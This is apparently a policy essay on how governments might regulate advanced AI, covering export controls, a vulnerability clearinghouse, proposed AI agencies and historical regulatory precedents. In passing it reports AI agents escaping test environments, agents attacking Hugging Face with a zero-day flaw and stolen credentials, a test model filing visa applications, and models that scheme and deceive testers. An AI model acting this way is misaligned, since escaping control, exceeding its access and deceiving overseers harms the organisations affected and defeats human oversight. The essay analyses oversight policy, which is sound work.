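| Remedy | Responsible agency | Harm it addresses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export license | US Commerce Department | Foreign use or copying of a powerful model | Misuse by Americans; how the model behaves |
| Supply-chain exclusion | US Defense Department | A supplier that could disable or alter a military system | Civilian uses; similar faults in other suppliers' models |
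| Clearinghouse for software flaws | US Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Flaws that a person or an AI agent could exploit | Stolen passwords; fixes that nobody installs; why an agent attacks |
| Fines and market restrictions | European Commission | Dangerous models on sale in the European Union | Possibly, failures during research and testing |
| Incident reporting, still being planned | British government | Slow responses; accidents that others could have learned from | Whether a developer may release a model |

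The clearinghouse is the hardest of these to explain by existing tools, since CISA knew more about software flaws than the Treasury. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programs. The Treasury may therefore have a smaller role in practice than the executive order gives it.

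A month later, experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organizations decide what to fix first. That help would still be useful, because a company with thousands of known flaws can't repair them all at once, and an AI model that finds more makes the choice harder. A list of flaws is also very valuable to attackers, so whoever keeps it has to be well defended. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that on December 1 members of Congress questioned financial regulators about cybersecurity after a breach of a Treasury system. The breach makes the unanswered question about protecting Gold Eagle's data more pressing, although it doesn't show that those data are at risk.

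The European Commission's powers would have suited the Fable case better than an export license. The Commission can order a developer to fix a weakness without making it withdraw the model, and it would not need to treat a chatbot's answer as an export or consider anyone's nationality. But it works much more slowly. Lutnick acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, while in December the Commission was reportedly still preparing to investigate the summer's escapes. If Amazon had found a truly dangerous weakness, such a delay could have mattered a great deal.

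Britain's plans for reporting incidents and near misses could help laboratories prevent similar incidents, though they would not stop any model. If one laboratory reported that an agent had found a way out of its test environment, others could close the same gap. Reporting also depends on trust, which may be harder to win now that California has used OpenAI's disclosures in court.

### Outside attackers or the model itself?

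Security agencies mostly deal with people trying to break in or steal. If they take charge of AI, they might focus on keeping attackers out and neglect research on how the models themselves behave.

Executive Order 14409 fits this worry. In the Federal Register text, Trump describes its aims as hardening computer systems against "external threats", protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries, and developing AI further. All six tasks in its section on upgrading American systems are about cyber defense. One is for the budget office to look for existing grant money for AI that detects software flaws, and another is for the personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists. The order includes no similar task to find money or staff to study misalignment.

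One of the two measures against Anthropic was about foreigners using a model, and the other was about a company interfering with one. Neither measure required research into what the model might do by itself.

But the order followed the alarm over Mythos, so any agency would probably have started with hacking. CAISI, a civilian center, also concentrates more on dangerous abilities than on misalignment. The Pentagon's research arm leads the main federal program on interpretability and control, and a defense agency that uses AI in weapons has its own strong reason to study how models behave.

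Spending would be better evidence than the wording of orders, but few useful figures are public. The NSA's budget is classified, including what it spends on testing models. The executive order gives no amount for the clearinghouse, and the AI Action Plan gives none for the Pentagon's research program. CAISI's budget covers all its work, without a breakdown. As a result, nobody outside the government can say whether American security agencies spend ten or a hundred times as much on hacking as on misalignment, or whether the Pentagon's research makes up the difference.

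Britain has published a little more. In 2025, UK AISI launched a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on alignment, which shows that a government can treat AI as a security matter and still pay for alignment research. UK AISI also employed alignment researchers before its name changed, which probably protected that work better than any description of its mission would have. The fund can't be fairly compared with the £115 million of defense money for biological security and AI incidents, because the amounts cover different periods and the larger one pays for two programs.

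### Can cyber defense contain a misaligned model?

Supporters of the security approach can reply that measures against attackers also limit what a misaligned model can do. To escape a test environment, an agent needs a flaw to exploit, just as a criminal does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used a previously unknown flaw. If Gold Eagle or a similar program had found and fixed it first, the attack would have been harder, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. Controls that prevent the theft of a model's weights should also help to stop the model from copying itself.

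This is a strong argument, and acting on it doesn't require understanding the model first. Researchers still disagree about why models misbehave, but engineers know how to repair software, separate networks and watch for unusual traffic. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made a similar point to Parliament about the escapes of 2026.

The defense is weaker when the model doesn't need to break in. The agents at Hugging Face also used stolen credentials, which a software patch would not have canceled. The Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications used a government form in roughly the way the public does. Companies increasingly give agents access to their email, code and payments because the agents aren't useful without it. Security teams have long had the same problem with dishonest employees, and they deal with it by limiting each person's access and checking how they use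 it.

Those methods can also work for AI agents, but they become harder to apply as agents work faster and in larger numbers than people can follow. A hospital that installs every patch still has to decide how much access to give the model it has bought. To decide, it needs to know how the model behaves when nobody is checking, and none of the remedies in the table would provide that information.

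## Would a single AI agency do better?

None of the main American proposals would put all four risks under one agency. Most would make one body responsible for testing advanced models, which would cover misalignment and part of biological misuse. Disinformation and most labor disruption would stay with the agencies that handle them now.

### The main designs

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The Federation of American Scientists would expand CAISI but keep it in the Commerce Department. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would start a testing program in the Energy Department. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a cabinet-level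 Department of Artificial Intelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Another option is a strong coordinator over the existing agencies. In an October 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for something close to this (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They want it to organize a national response in which CAISI, the Energy Department's laboratories and private testers all examine models. Three newer bills would instead create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

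| Design | Which of the four risks | Powers | Independence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security review agency | Biological misuse; misalignment that threatens security | Review before release; temporary orders to fix or restrict a model | Fixed, staggered terms; protected budget | Unclassified findings |
| Larger CAISI | Misalignment; biological misuse | Tests and warnings; Congress might add more later | Under the commerce secretary | Yearly report to Congress |
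| Energy Department program | Misalignment; biological misuse; part of labor disruption | Demands for code, data and weights; fines of at least $1 million a day | Under the energy secretary | Reports to developers and Congress, but not the public |
| Department of AI | Misalignment; other dangerous abilities | Bans, a pause, approval before release | Cabinet-level, with an expert advisory board | None in the sponsors' summary |
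| Coordinator | Potentially all four | Those that the agencies already have | Little, if it sits in the White House | None unless Congress adds one |
| Commerce regulator (three bills) | Mainly misalignment and dangerous misuse | Required evaluations; power to block a model | Under the commerce secretary | Differs by bill |

The Energy Department bill would give an agency an explicit mandate to address misalignment, which no federal body has now. The mandate covers systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, as well as "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. But a developer would only have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the energy secretary asked for, and its model would not have to pass the tests. The developer could still sell a model that deceived its testers, though Congress might learn of the deception from the program's yearly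 update.

The same bill counts a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse incident. The "and" makes it unclear whether job losses alone would qualify.

The larger CAISI would have few powers but very good access to the president. Its director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence brief and call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. It would also have 80 to 150 technical staff, compared with the roughly 30 people Rasser counts there now.

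Rasser's agency would have 30 days to review a model before release. It would also have a procedure for urgent dangers reported later, which would have suited the Fable case. The agency would have 72 hours to check the report against its earlier results and could then issue a temporary order. A narrow weakness might require only a patch and monitoring, while a more dangerous one could lead to restricted access. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline for explaining it in writing.

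The Department of AI would have the most power. Sanders and Casar would ban systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until the department had rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy a model, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If so, the department would have to start by deciding which existing products to take off the market.

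A coordinator could cover all four risks by borrowing expertise from other agencies. The Super Intelligence Force already does some of this coordination, and it can move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that it has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Congress could not have passed a law that fast, but the accord behind the task force is still voluntary.

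### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the jobs of helping private companies build nuclear power plants and making sure the plants were safe. Critics thought the first job weakened the second. In hearings that began in 1972, some researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the plants' emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed.

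Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

Four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission found that the regulator had concentrated on licensing plants and neglected broader safety questions, such as whether operators were ready for an accident, and that the old promotional attitude had persisted after the split. The operators at Three Mile Island had misread a stuck valve. Operators in Ohio had made the same kind of mistake eighteen months earlier, but nobody had made sure that other plants learned from it.

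It is hard to say how much the split raised the cost of building nuclear plants. That cost rose sharply in the 1970s, but it was already rising before 1974, and Three Mile Island led to many further requirements. The split also left out the nuclear weapons plants, where the Energy Department and its predecessors continued to oversee their own safety. The department now expects to spend more than $500 billion cleaning up its sites. Much of the contamination is older than the split, but separating the civilian regulator did nothing to fix oversight of the weapons plants.

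This history is a reason to worry about the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the Energy Department inherited the old commission's promotional role. The department now runs the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research with AI, and under the bill it would test models from companies whose help it wants. The Commerce Department has a milder conflict of interest. It does not develop advanced models itself, but it helps American companies sell AI abroad, and a commerce secretary who blocked a model would be blocking a potential export.

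### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that setting it up would cost about $3 billion over five years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the department's creation on its list of high-risk undertakings and warned that such changes can take five to seven years.

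One of the 22 agencies was the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which responds to natural disasters. GAO found that nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for police, firefighters and other emergency workers in the 2005 budget year went to programs focused on terrorism. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and congressional investigators later blamed poor preparation and confused leadership for much of the failed response.

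Dara Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that this neglect was partly deliberate, because the White House saw the merger as a way to move agencies away from older duties it valued less. But terrorism would have received more attention after 2001 under any arrangement. The Coast Guard, for example, had shifted ships and aircraft to port security before it joined the department.

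Combining agencies also didn't give the Department of Homeland Security a single overseer in Congress. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the department's leaders had to answer to.

Most proposals for an AI agency would not merge existing agencies, so they would mostly avoid the costs of combining payrolls and computer systems. But smaller missions could still be neglected. If a Department of AI took over disinformation and labor disruption as well, its leaders would probably spend most of their time on whichever risk had caused the latest emergency, and an escaped AI agent is much more likely to cause one than a slow fall in hiring.

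The slow start matters too, and who it burdens depends on the bill. Under Sanders and Casar's plan, advanced AI development would stop until the department was ready, so the delay would fall on companies. The Commerce bill known as the SAFE AI Act has no such pause, and new models would keep coming out during the 18 months before most of its measures took effect.

### The offshore-drilling regulator

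The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. The agency also had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

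The interior secretary ordered the agency broken up within a month of the explosion. By October 2011, separate offices were responsible for revenue, leasing and safety. GAO reported in 2012 that reviews of drilling plans and permits had slowed after the spill, partly because of stricter requirements. In 2016 it found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses, including in how it investigated accidents.

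The breakup removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it could not by itself provide engineers or better procedures. The new offices all still reported to the interior secretary.

AI testing has a similar shortage of qualified people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but let developers go ahead if it didn't finish in time. The paper points out that CAISI's capacity would limit how effective this requirement could be. With 30 people and several companies releasing models every few weeks, the center would miss many deadlines.

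Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. That money could improve testing under any of these designs, and without it a new agency would probably repeat the offshore bureau's experience.

### The case for specialist agencies

The four risks need such different remedies that one agency would struggle to handle them all well. It would need people who know the DNA suppliers to stop a suspicious order, and people who run benefits and training to help unemployed graduates. AI is also becoming part of products that other agencies understand well. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI, and the road-safety regulator investigates self-driving cars. A general AI agency would have to copy their expertise or take their staff.

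Combining the work in one agency could also let political attacks on one team harm the others. If the people who test models for misalignment had been in the same agency as the disinformation teams that the Trump administration closed or cut in 2025, they might have lost their jobs too. For the same reason, it would be unwise to give a new model-testing body any responsibility for judging political speech.

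Separate bodies can also back each other up. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which explains an early draft of one of the Commerce bills, uses this argument to defend letting state attorneys general share in enforcement. If federal officials refused to act, a state still could, as California has done against OpenAI.

These arguments are convincing for disinformation and labor disruption, and for the laboratory and outbreak parts of biological misuse. They are much weaker for misalignment, because no specialist agency exists to handle it. The same tests can often be used to check for misalignment, hacking ability and help with biological weapons, and a developer would rather give its unreleased model to one government team than to three.

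A model-testing agency could help the specialist agencies without taking over their work. Congress could require it to tell the health department when a model passes a threshold for biological risk, and the Labor Department when a model can do most of the work in a common job.

### Would the industry capture it?

A new AI agency could be captured, meaning that it could come to serve the industry it regulates. AI companies employ most of the people who understand advanced models, so the agency would have to hire from them, and its staff might hope to return to those companies. It would also depend on the companies for much of its information.

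Outside evaluators could have the same problem. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department but let AI companies pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

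Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this limit might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic describes the draft as sensible policy that it has supported openly since June.

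One objection to a single agency is that companies could capture it. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since a rival company's private warning set off the Fable order, and concludes that a statutory agency would carry "strictly less" risk. That goes too far, because a private warning can distort one decision, whereas a captured agency can make bad decisions for decades and give them official approval. But Rasser is right that companies already influence the government, and a written record would at least let outsiders see how.

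Rasser also proposes limits on staff moving between the agency and industry, funding from Congress instead of company fees, and several competing evaluators. Competition could backfire if developers chose their own evaluator, because they could look for the most lenient one, much as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would avoid this by assigning auditors itself. The FRONTIER Act, another of the Commerce bills, would have GAO report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

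### Would the White House control it?

A single agency would also be easier for a president to control, with only one director to replace and one set of findings to suppress. Many safety researchers already consider CAISI too politicized to be a credible regulator. Rasser agrees, and for that reason thinks its successor should have fixed terms and a protected budget.

Such legal protections help less than they seem to. They did not stop Trump from firing two members of the Federal Trade Commission, or his director of national intelligence from sharply cutting back the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

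A duty to publish by a fixed date may be more durable. Officials can break it, but people would notice, as they would if the monthly jobs figures didn't appear. Of the designs above, only Rasser's clearly requires an agency to publish its findings about the models it reviews. The larger CAISI would be closer to the president than the current center is, which would help in an emergency but make it easier for the White House to influence its conclusions.

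Dividing the work among several agencies protects it only if they answer to different people. The four disinformation teams all answered to the same president. State attorneys general and courts are harder for a president to control than another federal department.

### Where the bills stand

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed any of these bills. Any that it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

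Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later. Sanders and Casar's bill was always unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Rasser's agency and the larger CAISI are still only proposals, though in June a House committee advanced a bill to write the existing center into law.

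The three Commerce bills have the most momentum:

- The FRONTIER Act has been before House committees since the summer. Its lead sponsors were the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. It relies on outside auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.
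- The MONITOR Act, which Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require a license before a company could release an advanced model.

The bills also differ on what should happen to CAISI. The early draft of the FRONTIER Act put CAISI in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version never mentions the center and gives nearly all the work to a new under secretary of commerce. The essay argues that a new office probably wouldn't do better. Starting over could lose the staff and company agreements CAISI has built up, unless Congress moved them to the new office.

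Congress has become more willing to let states keep stronger rules. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three Commerce bills would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

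Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves the chances of a strong bill. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that the bill would still have to survive a veto from President Trump, who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the sponsors would need many Republican votes. Trump might also sign a moderate version. In May one of his economic advisers said the White House was studying a security review before release, similar to the approval process for new drugs.
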